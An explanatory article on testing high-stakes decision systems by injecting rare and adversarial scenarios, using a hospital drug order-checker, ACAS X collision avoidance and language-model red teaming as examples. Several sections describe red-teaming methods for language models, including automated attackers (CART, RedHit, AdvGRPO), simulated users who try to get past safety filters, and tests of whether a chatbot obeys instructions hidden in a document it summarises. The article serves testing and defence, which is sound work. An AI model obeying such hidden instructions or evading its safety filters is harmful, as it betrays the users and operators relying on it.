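# Injecting adversarial and rare scenarios into tests of high-stakes decision systems

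## What is an injected scenario, and why do ordinary test sets miss rare failures?

Injecting scenarios is a method of testing systems whose errors can kill, injure or ruin people. Testers take a sample of everyday cases, deliberately add many more rare or hostile ones than everyday use would supply, and record what the system does with them. The method is used in driving, medicine, aviation, banking and security screening, and by the companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, presents techniques from several such fields in one mathematical framework.

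A decision system takes a case as input and outputs a decision or an action. It can be software, a person, or both together, such as a radiologist who reads scans with the help of a program. A scenario is a description of a situation in which the system must decide, including how events unfold. For a system that drives a car, one scenario is a child running out from behind a parked van while the car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. An injected scenario is one that testers add on purpose so that it appears more often in the test than in use.

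### The order-checker

Suppose a hospital uses an order-checker, a program that reads every drug order a doctor enters and either lets it through or raises an alarm. It handles 1,000,000 orders a year. One order in 10,000 combines two drugs that are dangerous together, so about 100 patients a year depend on the alarm.

The hospital first tests the program on 2,000 randomly chosen past orders. Such a sample contains on average 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2 orders with the interaction, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000, or about 82%. So if the program never notices this interaction, the test will probably not reveal the failure. The hospital would need about 30,000 random orders for a 95% chance of including at least one with the interaction, and about two million, or two years of orders, to collect 200 of them.

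So the testers add 200 orders with the interaction to the 2,000 ordinary ones. As a result, two distributions that match in a purely random test now differ. The reference distribution is the stated set of probabilities that testers use to define a failure rate, usually the probabilities of real use. In it, the interaction has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The test distribution is the set of frequencies in the test, where the interaction now makes up 1 in 11 orders.

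### Why sampling more of the same does not work

The order-checker's arithmetic applies to any rare failure. To be reasonably confident that a system fails less often than some rate ε, a tester who samples at random needs at least 1/ε trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that judges the harm of one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles before it could trust the car. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gives an even stricter standard limit for critical aerospace systems, one failure in a billion hours of use. A single unit would take about 114,000 years to run for that long.

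Uesato and colleagues, then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, also measured how often random testing misses rare failures. They took programs that had learned to keep a simulated human body standing and started each trial from a random posture. A typical program fell once in about 110,000 trials. A random tester would have needed more than 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, more than the program's whole training had taken. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the program by random testing, 36 had not fallen by the end, so the test gave no way to choose among them, even though some versions were several times safer than others. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* says that random testing may spend almost all of its budget on safe cases that teach nothing.

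A test can also miss failures because real use differs in kind from the test. The hospital's past orders, for example, may come from a year before it opened a cancer ward. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from scale and shows that scale alone can make a test miss failures. Test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If one query in a million brings out a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a service that answers a billion queries each day will produce about 1,000 such answers in that time.

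Language models add a second source of chance, because the same query can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and they found many queries where this probability was above zero but below 1%. A tester who injects such a query and runs it once will usually record a pass.

An ordinary test can miss differences between systems that a hostile test reveals. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, trained four versions of a filter to block any continuation of a story that injured a character. On 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of which contained an injury, each version missed only two or three injuries, so the results did not distinguish the versions. The researchers then paid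 people to write injuries that the filter would let through. Without special tools, these people needed 20 minutes on average to beat the weakest version and 44 minutes to beat the one with the most training against attacks. The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because the filter's cutoff was laxer for the attackers than for the ordinary snippets.

### Rare and adversarial are different properties

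A rare scenario has a low probability in real use, whether or not the system finds it hard. An adversarial scenario is one that testers choose or build because it is likely to make the system fail. Rarity depends on the world the system works in, and stays the same if the hospital buys a different checker. Whether a scenario is adversarial depends on the system, and an order that defeats this year's checker may be easy for next year's. All four combinations occur:

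| | Common in use | Rare in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Not adversarial** | A routine painkiller at the usual dose | A drug for a disease the hospital sees once in ten years, at the textbook dose |
| **Adversarial** | A dose typed into the comment box, as doctors do every day, which the checker often misreads | The dangerous pair, with one drug under a foreign brand name missing from the checker's list |

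Ordinary sampling is good enough for the cases in the left-hand column. If the checker often misreads doses in the comment box, a test on 2,000 random orders will show it. Testers need to inject the cases in the right-hand column. If the checker fails on the foreign brand name, they have found a weakness they were looking for. A pass on the drug for the uncommon disease shows only that unusual orders aren't always hard.

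The 200 injected orders are rare by design, but they need not be adversarial. If the testers collect every such order from several years of hospital records, the set fairly represents the interaction as it occurs in practice. The set becomes adversarial if they keep only the orders that an older checker missed.

OpenAI took the adversarial approach to a problem almost exactly as rare as the order-checker's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The company therefore tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of the model gave acceptable answers in 27% of the test conversations and the October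 version in 93%. OpenAI warns that the test's error rates do not represent average traffic, so the 27% does not mean that nearly three in four distressed users had received a bad answer.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Testers inject rare scenarios because of tail risk, the risk from events that are improbable but severe. The usual starting point for making this exact is a paper from the nuclear industry's early years of risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce any risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

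R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk with a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. They build it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario. They reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. That formula gives the same result, 0.01 expected deaths, for a 1-in-100 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a hundred deaths, though hardly anyone would call them the same risk. Tail risk lies at the far end of the curve, where the damage is greatest and the probabilities are smallest. An average over all cases hides that end, and so does a single accuracy score. A checker that missed the interaction every time but handled every other order correctly would be 99.99% accurate.

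Each entry sᵢ is a category. "Pipe break" in a reactor covers breaks of many sizes, and "dangerous interaction" in the hospital covers many patients, doses and ways of typing the order. Kaplan and Garrick add that the categories should not overlap, so that an analyst doesn't count the same event twice.

Injection shows how the system behaves within a category, but not how common that category is. If the checker misses 20 of the 200 injected orders and one order in 10,000 carries the interaction, the hospital can expect about 10 missed cases a year. If the true figure is one in 2,000, it can expect about 50. The test result is the same either way, so someone has to estimate the frequency by other means, which is hard for rare events. OpenAI cautions that its estimates of how often users show signs of a mental-health emergency may change significantly, because small differences in measurement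 have a large effect on such low numbers.

The list itself also needs checking because the results don't show that a scenario is missing. If a second dangerous interaction exists and nobody thought of it, the testers won't inject orders that contain it, so they won't learn whether the checker would miss it. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If someone had asked him beforehand whether reaching into it was risky, he would have said no, which was reasonable given his list of dangers. They propose adding a category called "other", with its own probability, for everything the analyst has not thought of. How testers look for the scenarios that belong in it is a question of completeness.

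### Three purposes

People inject scenarios to find failures, to certify competence in a known category, or to estimate a failure rate. The same set of 200 orders seldom serves all three purposes, and much confusion about test results comes from using a set built for one purpose to serve a different one.

In what engineers call falsification, testers search for any scenario that makes the system fail, and they can stop at the first one. The scenario has to be possible and the system's response has to be wrong, but the testers don't need to know how probable the scenario is. They can make it as difficult as they like and try thousands of variants. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists falsification beside a more demanding task, finding the most likely failure, which does require a model of how probable different disturbances are. Falsification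 produces a list of defects to repair, and the length of that list depends on the testers' skill and patience as much as on the system's quality.

Certifying a system for a known category starts from a different question, such as whether the order-checker can be trusted with this particular interaction. The relevant figure is the conditional failure rate, the share of cases within the category in which the system fails, which was 20 in 200, or 10%, in the example above. The scenarios must have the same spread of doses, patients and typing habits as real cases in the category, and testers need enough of them to support whatever standard the hospital has set. If testers pick only the hardest orders, the 10% overstates the failure rate for the interaction as a whole. How often the category occurs does not matter for this purpose, because a hospital may reasonably insist on an alarm for a deadly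 combination however rarely doctors order it.

An overall failure rate takes the most work to estimate. The testers need cases from every kind of failure that contributes to the rate, along with the probability of each kind in the reference distribution. They must also correct for the extra rare scenarios in the test by giving each result an importance weight, which is the scenario's probability in the reference distribution divided by its probability in the test distribution. Without these weights, 20 failures among 2,200 test orders give a rate of 0.9%, which is not an estimate of the hospital's failure rate.

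Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor of where their simulated body would fall both to search for a fall and to estimate how often falls happen. Finding one fall took a median of 33 trials, while estimating the rate of falls to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000. A search needs only one fall, but an estimate goes wrong if the tester neglects any important way of falling.

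Published scores often don't separate these purposes. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator, for adding up failures in ordinary and critical situations without explaining how the mix relates to real roads. A car's total there depends partly on how many critical situations the organisers included. OpenAI is more careful in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where the tests for users under 18 concentrate on difficult cases and unlikely dangers. The company tells readers not to take the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use.

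### Red teaming and imperceptible changes

Much of the work of finding adversarial scenarios is called red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The practice began in the military and spread to cybersecurity, then to AI. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that it narrowed along the way, from critical thinking about a whole operation to a search for flaws in a single model. In the hospital, a narrow red team would attack the checker's software, while a broad one would also examine what happens when a tired doctor has already dismissed forty alarms that day.

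Red teaming can produce injected scenarios. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes how testers or automated attackers first probe the software until something breaks. The developers then sort the successful attacks and turn some of them into repeatable test cases for every later version. The resulting set depends on what the team was looking for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of red teamers, found that their goals shaped the prompts they collected, and that those prompts shaped what they counted as a successful attack. Participants who tested only single questions overlooked the harm that can build up in a long conversation. For the same reason, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses, particularly if the team had little time or limited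 access to the system.

In machine learning, "adversarial" also has a narrower meaning than the one used here. An "adversarial example" is usually an existing input x that an attacker alters to x′ while keeping the change within a small limit, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For example, the attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign by amounts no person would notice, and the program classifies it as a speed limit sign. The picture still shows a stop sign, so the correct answer is the same as for the original and nobody has to judge it again.

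An injected scenario is a new situation, such as a workman carrying a stop sign across the road under his arm, so someone has to decide what the car should do. Uesato and colleagues could leave that judgement to a simulator, which detects falls and crashes automatically, but Ziegler and colleagues had to pay people to read the snippets, with a third reader when two disagreed. Injected scenarios take this extra work, but they are more relevant to ordinary use than finely tuned pixel noise. Workmen do carry signs across roads, and a tester can try to estimate how often. Such noise practically never arises by accident, and its probability depends almost entirely on whether somebody wants to attack the car.

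## How do testers write or search for such scenarios?

Testers get scenarios to inject in four main ways. Experts can write them based on what they know can go wrong, or testers can alter real cases. Where a good simulator exists, testers can use a search algorithm to look for failures in it. For systems that work with text, a language model can write scenarios to testers' specifications. Each method finds some kinds of failure more easily than others.

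### Writing cases from hazards and incidents

An expert usually starts from the harm and works backwards. A hospital pharmacist might ask how a patient could bleed to death on the ward, and answer that a doctor orders an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone who already takes a blood thinner. The pharmacist then asks what could keep the order-checker from raising an alarm. Perhaps the blood thinner appears under a foreign brand name, or a nurse has typed it into the comment box, or two doctors enter their orders in the same minute. Each answer gives a test case whose correct output is an alarm. Testers can also start from incident records. If a patient bled, the pharmacist reconstructs the orders that the checker let through.

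*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers and sets out the standard terms car engineers use for the chain of events that leads to an injury. The chain begins with a weakness in the design, such as a camera program that works poorly in strong light. A triggering condition, such as sudden glare, makes the program miss the car in front. If the tracking software doesn't work out that car's position from earlier frames, the vehicle fails to brake, which is a hazard. People get hurt only if the hazard coincides with a dangerous traffic situation, such as a short gap to the car ahead on a motorway. To test whether the whole car is safe, an engineer has to combine the glare with the short gap, because glare on an empty road tests little more than the camera. The engineer first describes the scenario in words, then gives each feature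 a range (a gap of 10 to 40 metres, for example), and finally picks values to run.

Physicians wrote a set of test cases for *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of language models that sort patients by urgency. The set has 132 dangerous cases in 18 categories, including anaphylaxis, overdoses in children, suicide risk and drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. It also has 68 harmless cases. Without them, a program that called every patient an emergency would get a perfect score.

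Software teams can start from a list of risks instead of a list of diseases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists six categories of risk and a type of test for each. For example, testers check for factual errors by asking questions with agreed answers, and for privacy leaks by trying to extract confidential data. Another category is advice outside the product's purpose. If an assistant is meant to explain how a clinical-research program works, a tester asks it for a diagnosis and expects it to decline.

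Experts usually write plausible cases, and a single real accident can be enough to prompt one. But writing them takes time, and 132 cases spread over 18 categories average only about seven per category. Experts also write about the dangers they can picture, so they tend to miss failures caused by an odd combination of ordinary events or by a software quirk with no counterpart in medicine or driving. Zhang, Tao and colleagues say they know of no method that completely defines the conditions a driving system is meant to handle, so the list experts start from also has gaps.

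### Altering real cases

Testers who have real cases can change one detail of a case and keep nearly all the rest. Suppose the order-checker raised an alarm for a real order last March, but raises none when a tester replaces one drug's name with its Spanish brand name. The name change then caused the missed alarm. A case written from scratch doesn't allow that comparison.

In medicine, testers often change a case by planting a false detail in it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, gave six language models 300 simulated, physician-checked patient histories, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two of the inventions, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Each model answered every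 history three times, once under its normal settings, once with an added instruction meant to reduce invention, and once with the randomness in its answers turned off, for 5,400 answers in all. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and settings. The cautionary instruction cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. For the best model, GPT-4o, it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. Turning off the randomness made no significant difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced the tested models several times, but the test design works equally well on new ones.

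Made-up details are popular because they make grading easy. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Any substantive answer to those 45 is wrong, so graders don't have to establish the right one. But doctors hardly ever ask about a test that doesn't exist. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tried to make medical language models err, and judged that only 11 used situations a practising clinician could plausibly present. They judged the situations in the study by Omar and colleagues implausible.

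For a later study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Omar's group used real discharge notes, the summaries that a hospital writes when a patient goes home. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each note. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, describes a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers also used a set of simulated cases and 140 pieces of health misinformation from online forums.

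According to the trade-press summary *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, 20 models went through more than 3.4 million runs. The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated, but the models still accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases overall, and in nearly half of cases when it appeared in a discharge note. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%.

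Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the high rate at which models accepted falsehoods in discharge notes to the notes' apparent authority. That may be right, but the notes and the forum posts also contained different falsehoods. The notes' advice to treat a sore esophagus with cold milk sounds much more reasonable than a forum claim about putting garlic in the rectum, and a model might accept the milk advice for that reason alone.

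Testers can separate such causes by comparing matched versions of the same question. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses 8,627 medical questions with a fixed set of possible answers. One version of each question contains a fabricated clinical claim that points to a wrong answer. Another suggests the same wrong answer without any clinical content. Two more point to the right answer in the same two ways, and a fifth contains no hint. If a model goes wrong after the fabricated claim but not after the bare suggestion, the false clinical content misled it. If it goes wrong equally often after both, it may just be following hints.

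An alteration can also change more than the tester intended. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinical one, one shaped by money and job worries, and one shaped by family and tradition. The two non-clinical versions were 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as the clinical one, and most of them contained new medical details, such as a home remedy. In 900 ratings, no rater flagged an omitted or altered fact, but that check does not rule out additions. So if a program does worse when patients speak for themselves, the cause could be the voice, the length or the added medical details. The study therefore uses "voice" to mean all of these differences together.

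Altered cases are good at exposing weaknesses in situations close to ones that have already occurred, but they help little when the records contain no similar case to alter.

### Searching a simulator

Testers can use an algorithm to search for failures in a simulator. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the most likely failure, because a crash is nearly always possible and finding just any crash is not very useful. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any human or automatic driver to avoid it.

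They treat the world around the system as an opponent that makes a series of moves. At each step t the simulator is in some state sₜ, for example the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The opponent picks a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or a turn by one of the pilots. A model built from data or expert knowledge supplies the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of that disturbance in that state. The system under test reacts, the simulator moves to the next state, and the opponent picks again, until a failure occurs or time runs out. This is a sequential decision problem, meaning that each choice changes the situation in which the next one takes place. A program can learn to play the opponent by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning, if it receives a reward that matches the testers' aim. Here the aim is a sequence that ends in failure and has the highest possible probability,

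p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

The reward has three parts:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end;
- a fixed bonus R if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, for instance how close the two aircraft came.

The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certain event and becomes more negative as the event becomes less likely. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so each unlikely disturbance adds to the opponent's penalty. Suppose one collision needs three gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10, while another needs two events with a probability of 1 in 2 each and a third with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The gusts have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, and their logarithms add up to −6.9. The other sequence has a probability of 1 in 4,000 and a total of −8.3, so the opponent learns to prefer the gusts.

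The bonus must be large enough that the opponent first looks for any failure and then for a more probable one. Including the miss distance in the penalty speeds up learning, because otherwise every run that ends safely would receive the same final penalty, whether the aircraft passed ten metres or ten kilometres apart.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the equipment that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers couldn't read the internal state of the program they received, so their search controlled the disturbances indirectly, by choosing seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier point and try a different continuation. Monte Carlo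 tree search divided the attempts among these branches. It favoured branches that had earned high rewards so far, but gave a bonus to those it had rarely tried.

The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic, chosen so that the aircraft were likely to come into conflict. The search found a near collision from 18 of these, and from 25 of 100 starting positions with three aircraft. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. Because the starting positions were already dangerous and the search looked for the worst outcome from each, the 18% and 25% are not failure rates.

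In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react, so a pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search exposed a fault in how the systems coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages about which aircraft will climb and which will descend, and in rare cases all three aircraft receive contradictory messages and none gets out of the way. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults and not only oddities of the simulator.

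The researchers then ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the opponent for near collisions that happened with one system but not the other. Starting from 2,700 positions, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which avoids needless alarms but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A test that compared only overall safety would not have revealed this trade-off.

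The simulator affects what such a search finds. The sensors in this one had no noise, so the search could not find failures that noisy sensors cause. The simulator also left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots receive, which made sudden dives towards another aircraft seem more likely than they are. When the search finds no failure from a starting position, either none is possible from there or the algorithm missed one.

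In 2018, Uesato and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem. Their simulators reported only whether a program had failed, with no miss distance to guide the search, and their finished programs failed so rarely that an algorithm had almost nothing to learn from. But the programs had been trained by trial and error, and their early versions failed often. The researchers used records from that training to teach a neural network to predict the probability of failure in a given starting situation. To test a finished program, they drew a batch of starting situations at random, ran the program in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the program failed.

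The network's predictions can be far too high and still be useful, because the search uses only how they rank the scenarios. For example, if a sharp bend is ten times as dangerous as a straight road for both beginners and experienced drivers, testers can use beginners' records alone to choose where to test an experienced driver.

In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, random testing needed a median of 1,000 runs to find one failure, and the predictor needed five. Across five programs in each domain, the median reduction was 198-fold in driving and 3,100-fold with the simulated human body. Finding a fall took six minutes instead of 77 hours, after 70 minutes of training the predictor. The researchers also used the predictor to estimate the failure rate, with a correction called importance sampling. The method assumes that the finished program fails in much the same way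 as earlier versions, so the predictor has no basis for finding a weakness that none of them shared.

The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. That year, Lee and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had both worked on the collision-avoidance paper, applied adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars with other colleagues. Kochenderfer later co-wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, which covers such search methods. Feedback-driven search has also spread to the testing of language models. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) discusses examples including RedHit, which arranges attacks in a search tree and rewards the successful ones, and AdvGRPO, which trains an attacking and a defending model together by reinforcement learning.

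### Generating scenarios with language models

Testers can have a language model play the part of a chatbot's user, since no simulator covers everything that people might ask. They describe the behaviour that worries them, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document the chatbot was only supposed to summarise. The language model then writes situations that might bring out this behaviour in the chatbot.

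CART, which stands for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, is a system of this type from Microsoft Research. A model called the Challenger writes the tests, the Target is the model under test, and a Judge, also a model, assesses what the Target did. Testers supply a list of risk categories, a list of strategies for building a test, and a number of rounds. They can add a collection of existing test cases as raw material. Each round has seven steps:

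1. The system summarises the results so far for each risk category.
2. It picks a category and a strategy for the next test.
3. It looks for a related case in the collection, if there is one.
4. The Challenger writes a new test and states what a safe response would look like.
5. The Target responds. If it is an agent, a model that can take actions, it works with imitation tools that have no effect outside the test.
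6. The Judge records whether the Target failed, how severe the failure is, how far the harm could spread, how reproducible it seems and how confident the verdict is. It also suggests a follow-up test.
7. The system combines these ratings into a risk score, assigns a priority and saves everything for the next round.

The early rounds cover all the categories. Later rounds use a rule called Thompson sampling to focus on apparent weaknesses while still testing the other categories. For each category, the rule randomly draws one plausible value of the failure rate, and the category with the highest draw gets the next test. Categories that have produced many failures are chosen often. A category with few tests still has a wide range of plausible values, so it is sometimes chosen too. Because this loop alone might keep rephrasing one successful trick, CART also requires the Challenger to vary the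 subject, the user's role, the language and the format.

The Microsoft researchers compared CART with replaying a fixed set of prompts in three families of tests, one of them for agents with tools. For every Target with this baseline, CART found a higher share of failures and a higher average risk. Sometimes a Target handled the original test safely but failed when the Challenger placed the same danger in an ordinary task, such as a supply-chain approval.

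Part of this advantage arises because CART focuses its later rounds on areas where it has already found failures. Its share of failures should therefore rise even if the fixed prompts had touched on every weakness. The researchers say that the results do not show how often failures occur in real use. Adaptive stress testing includes a scenario's likelihood in its reward, but CART's risk score has no such term, so a high-priority finding may be a situation that no user will ever create.

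The choice of models affects the findings too. A model that writes effective tests is not necessarily a reliable Judge, and the search found different evidence with different pairings of Challenger and Judge. When another model reviewed the verdicts, its conclusions mostly matched them on whether a Target had failed, but matched less on why and how badly.

*HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou et al., 2026) ties its scenarios more closely to actual use by starting from a real text in the relevant field, such as a legal document or a medical conversation. From this text, a generator writes a background, a user's intention and a reason why the situation is risky. Another model then plays one of four types of user, from one who works behind every available safety filter to one who tries to get past them, and a third model audits the replies. The researchers generated 1,000 questions in each of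 six fields and kept 5,966 after screening them by hand. Risk was 2.97 times as high for legal questions as for encyclopaedic ones, and 4.3 times as high with the hostile user as with the best-protected one. The models included Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, which are small and several generations old, so these ratios are weak evidence about current systems.

Language models can produce varied scenarios with little effort, and they are good at finding settings in which a known danger looks harmless. They are less reliable on specialist detail. A generated drug order might combine doses that no doctor would prescribe, and a Judge that lacks the same specialist information might not flag the error. Like the experts' cases, the tests that language models write depend on the testers' list of dangers.

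### Making a failure repeatable

Developers cannot easily repair a failure they can't reproduce, and they cannot check whether the repair worked. In a simulator with controlled randomness, reproducing a failure takes almost no effort. Adaptive stress testing returns the sequence of seeds that led to a failure, such as a near collision, and anyone who feeds it into the same simulator gets the same result.

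Saved seeds may not reproduce the same aircraft turns once the system changes. If a new version of ACAS X tells a pilot to descend one second earlier, the aircraft end up in different positions, and the old seeds can then produce different turns. Testers can store the turns instead of the seeds. This keeps the turns fixed, but some may no longer make sense, such as a sharp turn towards an aircraft that is now somewhere else.

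With a language model, the record has to contain more. CART saves the test, its source, how the Challenger changed it, the full response or list of actions, the Judge's reasons, and the score. It also records when the Challenger or the Judge produces unreadable output, instead of silently dropping the round. Lost runs can distort a comparison because they may not be spread evenly. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, one small model gave no readable answer in 3.46% of all runs, but in 6.40% of those where the prompt merely named a wrong answer.

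For the hospital's foreign brand name, a usable record would contain the exact order, the versions of the checker and its drug list, the correct output, and the pharmacist's reason for it. The testers would then remove details one at a time. If the checker still gives no warning without the patient's age and the three other drugs, the failure doesn't depend on those details. Next they would write a few similar cases with other foreign names, since a developer could pass the original test by adding one name to the list. If the output varies from run to run, the test also needs a set number of repetitions and a pass mark.

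The finished case goes into a regression suite, a collection of tests that developers rerun after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* points out that the company supplying a language model can update it while the product's own code stays the same, so a hospital would have to rerun its suite after those updates too.

Rerunning old failures is better for checking old repairs than for finding new faults. To search for failures, Uesato and colleagues restarted their finished programs from every situation that had caused a failure during training, beginning with the most recent. With the simulated body, this took a median of 10,000 runs to produce a fall, compared with 33 for the learned predictor. One of the five programs passed all the old situations but still fell in others. To look for failures introduced by an update, testers can also use the side-by-side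 search that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X and TCAS, with the old version of the system as the baseline.

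## How is the probability of a scenario estimated and checked?

An expert can write a scenario, or a search algorithm can find one, without anyone knowing how often it happens. To calculate an importance weight, testers have to estimate its probability by counting occurrences in records, multiplying the probabilities of its steps, or asking experts. For some scenarios, such as a financial crisis or a deliberate attack, these methods may all fail to give a reliable estimate, and testers have to manage without one.

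### Counting in records

To turn a count into a probability, testers also need to know the exposure, the number of occasions on which the scenario could have occurred. The hospital recorded 100 dangerous pairs in a year's 1,000,000 orders, or 1 in 10,000. Such counts vary by chance, so the 95% confidence interval for the yearly average runs from about 81 to 122. The relative uncertainty is much larger for a pair that turned up only three times in the year. Its interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, with the upper end about 14 times the lower.

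Larger archives reduce chance variation but don't help with cases that never enter the archive. Crash researchers face this problem, as Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*. They wanted a set of rear-end crashes with the same mix of severities as on American roads. One US database covers only crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. A German one covers only crashes that injured someone, and investigators reconstructed the moments before impact from traces at the site and from witnesses. Both leave out minor bumps, and the exact cut-off is hard to determine. A third source, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,300 American cars between 2010 and 2013, includes minor crashes and near misses but few severe crashes.

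The researchers combined the sources and weighted each crash so that types the archives overrepresent count for less. They then fitted probability distributions to the weighted data and simulated 5,000 crashes from them. The result describes how crashes vary, but it doesn't give the probability of a crash per mile, because crash data don't include the miles people drove without crashing. To estimate that probability, testers need a source that includes total miles driven, such as the recorded everyday driving.

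### Multiplying along an event tree

When a whole sequence is too rare to count, its steps may be common enough. An event tree starts with an initiating event and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, provided that each one is conditional on everything earlier in the path:

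P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Analysts often replace the last term with plain P(B), which is correct only if the two failures are independent.

In the hospital, the initiating event is an order with the dangerous pair. The order-checker is the first safeguard and misses 10% of these orders. A pharmacist then reviews every order and misses 5% of the dangerous ones. Over ten years the hospital sees 1,000 such orders. If the two safeguards failed independently, 5 of them (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05) would get past both.

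Now suppose that the hospital goes through the files and finds this:

| | Pharmacist catches it | Pharmacist misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker raises an alarm** | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| **Checker misses it** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The checker still misses 10% and the pharmacist 5%, but 40 orders get past both, eight times the estimate. The pharmacist misses about 1% of the orders that carry an alarm and 40% of those that don't. This is likely because a foreign brand name that the checker doesn't recognise may be unfamiliar to the pharmacist too, and because a pharmacist who sees no alarm may read the order less carefully.

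No one could have learned this from the separate failure rates, which are compatible with any number of double failures from 0 (if the pharmacist catches everything the checker misses) to 50 (if the checker misses every order the pharmacist misses). Narrowing that range requires examining the two safeguards together. Testers can do this with little effort in an injected test, by mixing the orders the checker missed into the pharmacist's ordinary work.

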